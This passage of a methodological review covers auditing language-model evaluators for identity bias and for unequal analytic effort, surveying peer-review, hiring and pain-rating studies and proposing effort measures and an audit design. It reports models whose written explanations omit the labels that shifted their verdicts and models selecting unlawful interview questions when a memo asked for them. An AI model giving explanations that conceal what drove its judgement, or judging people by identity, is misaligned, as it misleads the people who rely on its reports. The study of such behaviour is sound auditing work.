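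Names can also carry information besides race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the files that Vohra and Ravikiran used, reports that two models took the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad in 70 and 100 percent of their ratings, compared with at most 10 percent for the Black and White names. A gap for those Hispanic names could therefore be a response to apparent immigrant status. Replacing names with other cues doesn't remove the problem. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which used 14.8 million prompts, found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, sometimes in opposite directions.

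### Universities and careers in peer review

Cues about an author's professional standing have more consistent effects. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each model reviewed every paper under author names from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. All nine gave papers a better score under the highly ranked university more often than under the lower-ranked one. With accepted papers, GPT-4o mini gave the better score to the highly ranked affiliation in 15.3 percent of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 6.2 percent, and gave equal scores in the rest. The figures were 25.2 and 7.4 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and only 1.7 and 1.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

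Many of the ties occur because the models give whole-number ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore also calculated a "soft" rating from the probability the model assigns to each possible score:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

where r is a score from 1 to 10 and P(r) is its probability. For example, suppose a model gives a score of 6 a probability of 70 percent and a score of 5 a probability of 30 percent. With a different university, the probabilities are 55 and 45 percent. The most likely score is 6 both times, but the soft ratings are 5.70 and 5.55.

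Soft ratings broke nearly all the ties in Ministral 8B, a small model. With accepted papers, the highly ranked university now came out ahead in 68.6 percent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6 percent. These percentages don't measure the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 1.

Every model also tended to favour an author with 100 papers at leading venues over one with none, and rarely did the reverse. Most models favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. Differences between male and female names were smaller and varied in direction. In most models, the preference for highly ranked universities was stronger among the rejected papers. A prestigious affiliation may therefore make a model less sensitive to the quality of the paper, but confirming this would require the sizes of the score differences.

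Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, ran a larger experiment with GPT-4o mini alone and found small effects. They took ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, and attributed each to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model acted as editor and as reviewer, giving 402,500 responses. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities scored 1.0 percent lower when it acted as editor and 0.6 percent lower when it acted as reviewer, a difference of at most one point out of 100. The share of reviews recommending rejection was also higher for these papers, at 7.2 percent compared with 6.7 percent, which was barely statistically significant. This increase was larger for women than for men, and that difference remained significant after correction.

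Before the experiment, GPT-4o mini could name who really wrote six of the ten papers, so Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. Otherwise the model might have ignored the invented author or judged the paper by the real author's reputation.

Both studies varied personal and professional cues in the same models, so the effects of the two kinds of cue can be compared more fairly than if the names came from one study and the universities from another. In GPT-4o mini, an author's race or gender changed the average outcome by no more than 0.3 percent. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid racial and gender bias but not to ignore prestige. That is plausible, but neither study tested the effect of training or included a model from 2026.

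### Nationality and expert labels

Stating an author's nationality produced larger shifts, but mainly on a few political topics. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The conditions included no stated source, "a person", "a person from China" and another language model. *Science Advances* published the final paper in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

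When the statements had no stated source, average agreement was generally above 90 percent. Attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell most overall, by about 6 percentage points. On Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza combined, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points, Grok 2's by 14, o3-mini's by 3 and Mistral's by 5, though the Mistral result was statistically uncertain.

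The effect was uneven even within those three topics. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23 points on Ukraine but rose by 1 point on Gaza, which implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan. The University of Zurich's press summary of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, gives a figure of "up to 75 percent", which is well above these averages.

The models' explanations suggest that the nationality label led them to judge whether an opinion suited its supposed author, which is different from having a low opinion of that author. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it came from "a person", and discussed whether the argument was coherent. It rated the same statement 0 when it came from "a person from China", because it expected a Chinese person to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal healthcare 0.95 from "a person"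 but 0 from "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it did not fit the American system.

Labels of expertise also influence model evaluators. *The Silent Judge* (2025) and its follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), asked models to choose between two answers and swapped the labels identifying each answer's source. The models tended to prefer an expert's answer to an ordinary person's, a person's to a language model's, and a language model's to one of unknown origin. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a claim about the correct verdict swayed model evaluators most when it was attributed to an expert in the field.

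*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on 220,564 prompts about factual claims. Adding a citation, real or invented, led to more hallucinated content, but the cited journal's prestige and the author's apparent background made a negligible difference. Prestige may have mattered less here than in peer review because the models were given short claims rather than whole papers to review.

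### What the models wrote

A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether a label influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, none of the explanations mentioned the labels that had shifted the verdicts, and in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, they rarely did. But explanations can show which parts of the evidence the model discussed, and several of the verdict studies collected text that other researchers could analyse for analytic effort.

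| Study | What the models produced | What it could show about effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | One word, with reasoning switched off where possible | Nothing |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Numbers, mostly with reasoning switched off | Reasoning tokens for a few models |
| Gaebler and colleagues | A summary of each candidate | Which qualifications it covers |
| Keita and colleagues | A short recommendation | Which qualifications it mentions |
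| Young and Matthews | One sentence, plus reasoning in some configurations | Mainly reasoning tokens |
| Germani and Spitale | A very short explanation, plus DeepSeek's reasoning | Mainly the length and content of the reasoning |
| Howell and colleagues | Review comments | Number and content of comments |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Detailed reviews of full papers | Which parts of the paper they examine |

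The data from Germani and Spitale and from Young and Matthews are public. DeepSeek's reasoning is the most promising part for measuring analytic effort, because it covers the same 4,800 statements under nine source labels and with no label. The short explanations are less useful because one sentence is too little to show how much a model checked.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues quote a peer review by Gemini in which an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Such a remark lengthens a review without examining anything in the paper, so an effort audit would have to exclude it from the measure of effort. Howell and colleagues counted the comments in their reviews and found slightly more for the less prestigious universities, though the difference was statistically weak. They requested the comments and the scores separately, so their data can't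 show whether a review with more comments led to a different score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found subtle differences in wording between résumé summaries written under different names.

When a study records only verdicts, even equal treatment reveals little about how the model reached them. In the first pain study, Llama 3.2 3B gave each of the six cases the same pain rating every time, whoever the patient was and however often the researchers asked. In one case, the patient had severe pain in her side and blood in her urine. Nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether the model had considered the urine test or only the pain.

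## How can the effort a language model spends be measured?

Reasoning tokens are the easiest measure of effort to collect, but a higher count can mean that a model checked more, had more difficulty or repeated itself. An audit therefore also needs a measure tied to the evidence, such as how many important points in the evidence the model's review addresses, or how much the model's score changes when auditors plant a flaw in the evidence.

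### Two reviews of one report

Suppose the bus-lane report contains a mistake. Its table lists daily savings of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 3 minutes, which average 3, but its text gives the average as 4. Before running the model, an auditor lists five points that a careful reviewer should address: the wrong average, the missing Sunday figures, the sound correction for bad weather, the lack of a comparison street and a passenger survey with only twelve replies. The model then writes two reviews. The short one reads:

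> The savings in the table average 3 minutes, not 4. Why are the Sunday figures missing? The correction for bad weather is sound, but without a comparison street, the saving could be due to lighter traffic.

The long one reads:

> This is a promising, clear and well-organized report on a timely topic. The finding that buses now run faster will be useful to planners in many other cities. More data, ideally from a larger study, would make the conclusions more convincing. The report should also include figures for Sundays.

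The auditor also corrects the average and asks for new scores under the same conditions.

| | Short review | Long review |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 35 | 69 |
| Distinct reasons | 4 | 5 |
| Evidence coverage | 4 of 5 points (80%) | 1 of 5 points (20%) |
| Checks visible in the text | 1 recalculation | none |
| Score with the error, then without it | 5, then 7 | 7, then 7 |
| Evidence sensitivity | 2 points | 0 points |

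The long review has almost twice as many words and one more reason, but it addresses a quarter as many of the listed points.

### What each measure captures

The crudest measure is whether the model reasons at all before it answers. Claude models can skip reasoning on a simple request, according to *Thinking*, an Anthropic guide for developers. A yes-or-no record can reveal that a model stops reasoning under one name, but it doesn't distinguish 20 tokens of reasoning from 20,000. The record is still useful alongside the average token count, because the average can hide a difference in how often the model reasons. For example, if a model reasons in 50 percent of its responses under name A, using 800 tokens each time, and in 40 percent under name B, using 1,000 tokens each time, the average is 400 tokens per response for both names.

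One way to measure effort is to count reasoning tokens, which requires no judgement about the content and isn't affected by a wordy answer. But one name may take two tokens and another six, so repeating the longer name raises the count without any extra analysis. In *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, a plan for an experiment on reasoning in different languages, Zhu and Wang (2026) warn that a response can also be short because the model answered prematurely or hit its token limit.

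Answer length can be measured for every model, so it is useful when a provider reports nothing about reasoning. But it depends heavily on the instructions and the model's writing style, and padding inflates it.

Counting distinct reasons excludes some of the padding. The long review's requests for more data and for a larger study count as one reason, because they are the same complaint. Somebody still has to decide whether two remarks give the same reason, and generic praise counts as much as a specific criticism.

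Evidence coverage compares the response with the auditor's list:

evidence coverage = listed points that the response addresses ÷ all listed points

Generic remarks get no credit. Writing the list before seeing any response stops the auditor from fitting it to the results, and whoever scores the responses should not see the names. The measure still depends on the quality of the list, because a model gets no credit for finding a real problem that the auditor overlooked. A response can also mention a point without examining it. For example, "The average saving looks right" mentions the average but misses that it is wrong, so the auditor should record separately whether each comment is correct.

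Researchers use a related check on people. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked human resources professionals to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Items 101 and 182 were instructions to select those items. In one group of 149 people, only half selected both. Among those in this group who had received no reminder of the law, the people who selected both chose unlawful questions 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for everyone. An auditor could plant similar instructions in a long file for a model, but the model might follow them without analysing anything around them.

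When a model can open files or run programs, its log records the checks it made with those tools. A logged recalculation of an average is better evidence of checking than the model's claim that the figures are correct. The log omits calculations that the model does in its reasoning. It may also include repeated or irrelevant checks, so an auditor should count only distinct checks that bear on a listed point.

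Evidence sensitivity requires two versions of the evidence:

evidence sensitivity = average score for the sound version − average score for the flawed version

The auditor calculates this measure separately for each identity and needs no access to the model's reasoning. It can expose a model that gives plausible scores regardless of what it is scoring. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found an extreme case with 18 two-option dilemmas. They swapped the labels A and B in half of their requests, so a model that responded to the content should have switched letters too. Through a client that left little room for reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly gave the same letter under both labelings in all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning on, it did so in 4. A model with no preference would do so in about 6 by chance.

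Such improvements did not always come from more reasoning. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.8 repeated its letter in 11 dilemmas through a subscription program and in 7 through Anthropic's direct interface. Turning reasoning on reduced the number to 4.

Evidence sensitivity measures results, so it can't establish effort by itself. A weak model may generate 10,000 tokens and still miss the error. A model may also find the error under both names but deduct two points from one author and four from the other, which is unequal severity. Recording whether each response mentions the planted flaw helps separate these cases.

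### What token counts track

Token counts rise with difficulty. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, essentially every model produced longer reasoning on harder questions.

*AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) found a similar pattern in judgements of offensive content. Davidson showed American adults and three reasoning models nearly 30,000 pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to violate a content policy. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, the models used 1.06 to 1.15 standard deviations more reasoning tokens than for other pairs. People took about 4.5 seconds longer, or 40 percent of their median time. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro returned readable reasoning. When two posts were equally offensive, it typically classed both as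 violations, then compared details such as the topic and the user's identity.

The extra tokens in that experiment reflected a closer decision. So if an author's name moves a report closer to the borderline between two scores, the model could reason for longer without being more careful with that author's work.

Researchers disagree about how much to infer from the similarity to human response times. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) treats it as an observed regularity that doesn't require models and brains to work alike. It also tests several effort settings, partly to answer criticism that reasoning text is a poor measure of thinking effort.

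Models that reason at greater length tended to do worse in two comparisons, which suggests that longer reasoning does not mean better analysis. On the interactive puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026), average reasoning length (on a log scale) and success had a correlation of −0.75 across ten models. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful, used 319 tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32 percent of the tasks. *CLASHarness* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.70 across ten models on computer-use tasks.

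When *CLASHarness* raised the effort setting from low to high, five of the ten models did better, four did not change, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5 to 3.0 percent because repetitive reasoning used up its allotted steps. These figures don't rule out token counts as a measure of effort in an identity-swapped audit, because the audit compares a model with itself.

Even within one model, long reasoning often accompanies failure. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 translate logic into a form a computer can check. The median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens (estimated from character counts) as the median successful one. Difficulty may explain much of this, since harder items tend to take longer and fail more often.

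*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same item, mainly using 400 visual puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas models' reasoning was longer when they failed. Without the control for difficulty, models' reasoning was about 2.2 times as long when they were wrong as when they were right. Many people seem to have given up early. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts, the median number of edits to the puzzle grid was 16, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

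The pattern was weaker on a task about relations between things. When Wang analysed the models separately from the people on that task, the models' successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, though each model made only five to eight errors. The data also contain only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle, whereas an auditor compares repeated runs of one model.

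Failed reasoning also had more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", on the visual puzzles and more repeated phrases on the relations task than successful reasoning of similar length. An auditor who can read the reasoning could check whether a longer trace under one name contains the same kind of filler.

More reasoning can also make a judgement worse. *HireWatch* gave models a company memo requiring questions that break employment law. The share of unlawful questions selected rose from 63 to 80 percent when Gemini 2.5 Pro was switched from minimal reasoning to low effort, and from 20 to 35 percent when reasoning was turned on at low effort for Qwen3 235B. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on complex questions about other people's beliefs.

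### Equal length, unequal progress

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) cut off models' reasoning at chosen lengths and recorded which answer the model favoured at that point. On one set of exam questions, Qwen3-14B answered 50.4 percent correctly without reasoning, 60.0 percent with up to 512 tokens of reasoning and 76.6 percent with up to 8,192. Substituting an equally long passage of reasoning from another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, so the content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length.

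Carlon and colleagues then let OpenAI's open gpt-oss models finish answering at low or medium effort, and stopped the high-effort run on the same question after the same number of tokens. The lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At 512 tokens, they did better mostly because they had already finished and the high-effort runs had not. High-effort runs could reach higher accuracy if the researchers let them finish.

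They also found that a simple instruction could shorten reasoning without making it worse. Telling Qwen3-14B to be concise and settle on a usable answer early reduced its median reasoning from 1,083 to 679 tokens and raised its accuracy at the 512-token cut-off from 59.7 to 63.5 percent. If an audit finds 400 fewer tokens under one name, the model may have skipped a check or reached the same conclusion more directly.

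### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose measuring the computation behind each token instead of counting tokens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Applying the same final step to an earlier layer shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in the late layers. For a model with L layers and a response of T tokens, the calculation has four steps:

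1. For each token t and layer l, convert the layer's internal state into a set of probabilities, p(t, l).
2. Measure how far these are from the last layer's probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and, measured in bits, at most 1:

   D(t, l) = H(½p(t, L) + ½p(t, l)) − ½H(p(t, L)) − ½H(p(t, l))

   H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.
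3. Find the first layer where D(t, l) is 0.5 or less. This is the token's settling depth, c(t).
4. Count the tokens that settle in roughly the last 15 percent of layers, and divide by the length of the response:

   deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with c(t) ≥ 0.85L, rounded up) ÷ T

In a 36-layer model, the late layers are layers 31 to 36. If 30 of the 200 tokens in a response settle in those layers, the ratio is 0.15. Common words such as "and" often settle early, while the number after an equals sign tends to settle late.

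The threshold is generous enough that a token can count as settled at a layer whose top prediction differs from the last layer's. Suppose the last layer gives "3" a probability of 90 percent and "4" a probability of 10 percent. An earlier layer that gives them 20 and 80 percent has a divergence of about 0.40, which is low enough for the token to count as settled. A token also counts as settled early if the prediction comes close to the last layer's in an early layer and then moves away again.

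Chen and colleagues tested the deep-thinking ratio on eight versions of open models and four sets of mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups, then did the same for length and other measures. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the ratio and −0.594 for length.

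The improvement over length is smaller than it appears from those numbers. Simply preferring shorter responses would give a correlation of +0.594, and a measure of the model's confidence reached 0.605. Correlations across five group averages also tend to be much higher than those across individual responses. Longer responses were sometimes more accurate, as with GPT-OSS-120B at low effort on three of the four question sets.

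Another test selected among responses to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. On the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a vote among the half of GPT-OSS-120B's responses with the highest ratios was right 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.7 percent for all responses and 86.7 percent for the longest half. The test computed the ratios from only the first 50 tokens of each response, which suggests that they partly reflect how a response begins, not how much work follows.

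The main obstacle to using this ratio in an identity-swapped audit is that the calculation needs the model's internal states, which an auditor can read in an open model but not through the ordinary interfaces to Claude or GPT. The ratio also doesn't show which parts of the evidence the model considered, and the model might need more layers to settle on an unusual name, regardless of the evidence.

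### Visible reasoning and the computation behind an answer

Part of a reasoning trace may come after the model's answer is effectively fixed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. That probability often jumped to a high level in a single step and then stayed there. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little effect on performance. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also separates the tokens a model generates before and after its predicted answer stops changing.

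How much of a model's reasoning is unnecessary depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal states. On easier questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, well before the written reasoning pointed to one. On harder questions, the probes and the text converged on an answer at about the same time, which is consistent with the model using the reasoning to reach it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) also found evidence of useful reasoning when it stopped Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, after each step of school arithmetic problems. Of the problems the model eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 5 percent correctly after the first step.

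This problem is therefore more likely to affect an audit of short, easy reports than an audit of reports with difficult calculations. Under one name, a model might settle on a score of 6 after 200 tokens and then write 600 more justifying it, which would look like a large difference in effort between the names. With an open model, the auditor can stop the reasoning at several points, ask for a score each time and count only the tokens before the score stops changing.

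A model's written reasoning can also misstate the reasons for its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models wrote plausible arguments for "yes" to both, or "no" to both. The rate of these contradictions reached 13 percent in one production model, but was 0.37 percent in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning on. Contradictions are the easiest kind of unfaithful reasoning to detect, so these rates don't show how often a model fails to mention that a name influenced its answer.

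### What providers report

Anthropic's interface provides a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model, instead of the raw reasoning. On newer models it omits even the summary unless the customer asks for it. The length of a summary is a poor substitute for a token count. When Nghiem and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from low to high effort in the company-memo test, its reasoning tokens increased by 109 percent, but the number of characters in the reasoning text they received increased by only 75 percent.

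Some interfaces don't provide a usable count of reasoning tokens. Nghiem and colleagues received no separate count for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they counted the characters in the reasoning it returned, which Anthropic says is a summary. Anthropic's current documentation does show a record with a separate count. A reported zero may be an error. In *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user shows a response that contains reasoning text but reports no reasoning tokens. Other counts are coarse, such as Davidson's for OpenAI's o3, which came in multiples of 64.

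A model's total output count includes its reasoning tokens, so an auditor has to subtract those to get the length of the visible answer. OpenRouter connects customers to many companies' models, and its guide *reasoning tokens* gives the example of a 302-token response in which 301 tokens were reasoning and one was visible.

Effort settings with similar names can produce very different amounts of reasoning. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models about moral dilemmas using each provider's version of light reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per response, GPT-5.5 averaged 84 and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. Claude's standard deviation was 45, larger than its average, so many of its responses probably contained little or no reasoning. For a model like this, the share of responses with any reasoning may be more informative than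 the average token count.

The same effort setting can allow different amounts of reasoning within one service. According to the documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenRouter converts effort levels into token budgets for some models. Low effort allows 20 percent of the maximum response length and high effort 80 percent, with a minimum of 1,024 tokens. If the maximum is 16,000 tokens, low effort allows 3,200. If it is 4,000, low effort allows 1,024, because 20 percent would fall below the minimum. An auditor who changes the maximum partway through an experiment therefore also changes the reasoning budget.

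Reasoning often can't be turned off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to turn it off, and in the "off" setting that Nghiem and colleagues used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they only requested as little reasoning as possible.

A low token limit can also cut the model off while it is still reasoning, before it produces an answer. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Discarding incomplete responses removes the longest ones, so if a name leads to more reasoning, the audit will underestimate the gap. The auditor should report how many responses were discarded for each identity.

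### A minimum set of measures

An audit of written reviews should record at least the number of reasoning tokens, the share of responses with any reasoning, evidence coverage and evidence sensitivity. The first two are easy to collect and describe how much the model generated before answering. Coverage shows whether that text led to comments on the evidence, and sensitivity shows whether the evidence affected the score. Answer length is also worth recording, mainly to check whether a difference in coverage comes from one set of reviews being longer. If the model has tools, the auditor should also count the distinct, relevant checks it makes.

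Together, these measures can distinguish cases with the same token count. If a name adds 400 reasoning tokens but changes neither coverage nor sensitivity, the model reasoned at greater length but showed no sign of examining the evidence better. If the model also makes more correct comments on the listed points and lowers its score more for the planted flaw, closer scrutiny is a much better explanation. If coverage rises but sensitivity does not, the model wrote about more of the evidence but did not use it to separate sound work from flawed work.

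If a provider reports no reasoning count, an auditor can still use the two content measures. If the model returns only a score, only evidence sensitivity can be measured, so an auditor who expects only scores should prepare sound and flawed versions of every report before the first run.

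## How should an effort audit be designed and analysed?

A model's reasoning about the same report can easily be 50 percent longer in one run than in the next, so an audit may need thousands of runs to detect an effort gap of 5 percent. The audit also has to rule out gaps not caused by the identity. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model puts different amounts of effort into reports by women and by men. The reports are two-page evaluations of local transport schemes, like the one on the bus lane, and the model writes a review of each and scores it from 1 to 10.

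### Preparing the reports

The auditor first removes any clues to the author's identity, such as names, acknowledgements and remarks like "as a mother of two". A leftover clue stays in every version and can clash with one of the swapped names. If a report signed "Daniel Bennett" includes the remark about being a mother, the model may spend extra tokens on the mismatch, which would look like extra effort on men's reports.

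Software alone may not remove every identity clue from the texts used in an audit. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, had eight models summarize 182 public comments on American regulations, varying the names and occupations attributed to the commenters. The researchers planned to check 10 to 15 percent of the comments after software removed identity clues, but the results needed so much correction that they reviewed every comment by hand.

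The auditor then makes a flawed copy of each report, for example by changing an average so it no longer matches the table, and lists the points a careful review should address. The model reviews both versions under both identities. With sound reports alone, the audit couldn't measure evidence sensitivity, and it could miss a gap between identities that appears only when a report is flawed. The flaws should vary in kind and position, because if they were all on the first page, a model that read only that page could catch every one.

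### Choosing the names

The audit uses at least twenty women's names and twenty men's names, in pairs that share a surname, such as Laura Bennett and Daniel Bennett. This way, anything the surnames suggest about class or ethnicity is the same for both groups. The first names should be about equally common and have about the same number of tokens.

The audit needs this many names because a model may react to a particular name. Kim and colleagues used only two for each combination of race and gender. The summaries changed more than average under three of their four Asian names but not under the fourth, Hung Nguyen, so an audit with only that name would have reached a different conclusion.

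The auditor checks that the model detects the gender cue by showing it each named report in a separate conversation and asking for the author's gender. Asking during the review would draw attention to gender and could change the review.

A name is also only one way to convey gender, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reports that results can depend on the cue. This is a good reason to repeat a smaller part of the audit with another cue, such as a pronoun in a one-line biography. If the two cues give different results, the auditor can make claims about names but not about gender.

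### Baselines and placebo cues

The auditor also needs reviews with no identity, because comparing women's names with men's doesn't show which group the model treats differently from an anonymous author. In these reviews, "Author: Laura Bennett" could become "File: Transport 27", since deleting the line would change the layout as well as the identity. Won and colleagues point out that any added introductory text can shift a model's answers, so they used irrelevant text as their control instead of no text. In the public-comment study, the baseline had no opening sentence or signature, so comparisons with it mix the effect of identity with the effect of extra text. Comparisons between two identities don't have this problem.

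Placebo cues, such as replacing Laura Bennett with Rachel Bennett, show how much the results change when the author's gender stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot on a medical agent with two placebos, which were an irrelevant detail (the patient's eye colour) and an invented nationality. They also repeated the original prompt exactly. The repeat changed 5 of the agent's 24 decisions. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US health insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6. Without the repeat, those six changes would have looked like an effect of the description.

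Even this comparison was unreliable, because when the model declined one of the original prompts in the pilot, the researchers sent it again with extra text that the other versions lacked. An auditor can prevent this by generating every prompt from one template and saving exactly what the model received.

The size of the noise floor depends on the placebo. *Lost in Translation* (2026) compared models' scores on 92 English items with their scores on harmless rewordings of the same items. Scores typically differed by 0.005 when another model reworded the items, and by 0.019 to 0.030 when the items were machine-translated into other languages and back. Scoring the identical text again gave the same scores, so repeats alone would have put the noise floor at zero. An effort audit therefore needs both repeated prompts and several placebo names.

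The floor also differs between outcomes. In their main experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a model ten times on the same 16 medical cases and compared every pair of runs. The model's decision about intensive care differed in 2.2 percent of pairs, while its decision about caution with controlled drugs differed in 17.9 percent. The floor for reasoning tokens may likewise be a poor guide to the floor for evidence coverage.

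### Running the requests

Each review takes place in its own conversation, so the model can't compare the two names. Every run under a woman's name has a matching run under a man's name, with the same report, surname and prompt wording. The auditor sends all the requests in random order and records the time of each. If all the men's reports went first and the provider updated the model halfway through, the effect of the update could look like a gender gap.

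An effort audit keeps the model version, provider, effort setting and maximum response length fixed throughout. Young and Matthews tied each model in their pain study to one provider and turned off automatic rerouting, so a request would fail rather than go to a different server. Batch size, the number of items processed together, can also matter. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), changing it altered up to 3 percent of one small model's choices.

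Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove chance variation. A hosted model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested at that setting still gave inconsistent results in 2.3 percent of comparisons. A temperature of zero can also make reasoning length vary more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* reports that GPT-OSS-20B's token counts had a standard deviation of 2,801 at temperature zero and 224 at the recommended setting. At zero, some questions led to very long, repetitive reasoning. It is better to test at the setting people will use in practice, with enough repeats to average out the noise.

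Another shortcut is to give both identities the same random seed, a number meant to make a model's random choices repeatable. Young and Matthews found that this reduced noise in most models with reasoning off, but not in any model, hosted or local, that they ran with reasoning fully on.

Models also differ in how many repeats they need. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 may solve a problem briefly in one run and struggle at length in the next, while reasoning length in QwQ and Qwen3 is more of a fixed style. A pilot of perhaps twenty reports, with ten runs each, would give a first estimate of how much the audited model varies between runs.

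Some runs will hit the length limit before they produce a review. In the larger pain study, 70 of 58,080 responses were invalid, and at least 52 of those had used all 6,000 allowed tokens on reasoning. To check whether the failures clustered under particular identities, Young and Matthews shuffled them among the identities within each case, and found no sign of clustering. An effort audit should include the same check and keep the unfinished runs in the token analysis, treating their recorded length as a minimum.

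### Coding the reviews

Before anyone codes the reviews, the auditor replaces names and pronouns with neutral markers and shuffles the order. Otherwise the coders, whether people or language models, might read a vague comment more generously under one name than another. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) gave 19 models bland self-descriptions, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home", under different names. Each model, on average, rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names.

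Two people should code a sample of the reviews separately. If they often disagree, the instructions need work before the main coding starts.

### The statistical model

Token counts are usually skewed. For Qwen3-235B, *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) found that most medical questions took 1,000 to 2,000 reasoning tokens but some took more than 10,000. A few long runs can raise the average well above the typical count. For example, nine runs of 1,500 tokens and one of 10,000 average 2,350. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of long runs and makes differences correspond to ratios of token counts, so a gap of 0.0488 in natural logs means 5 percent more tokens. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the auditor separately analyses the share of runs with any reasoning.

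A suitable model for the tokens in one run is

log(tokens) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂F + β₃AF + uᵢ + vᵢA + nⱼ + wₖ + ε

The variable A is ½ for a woman's name and −½ for a man's, and F is ½ for a flawed report and −½ for a sound one. With this coding, β₁ is the average effort gap, β₂ is the effect of the flaw, and β₃ is how much the gap differs between flawed and sound reports. These fixed effects are the quantities the auditor wants to estimate.

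The next terms are random effects, which treat the particular reports, names and prompt wordings as samples from larger sets. Some reports (uᵢ), names (nⱼ) and wordings (wₖ) lead to more reasoning than others. The term vᵢ lets the gap for report i differ from the average. The last term, ε, is run-to-run noise.

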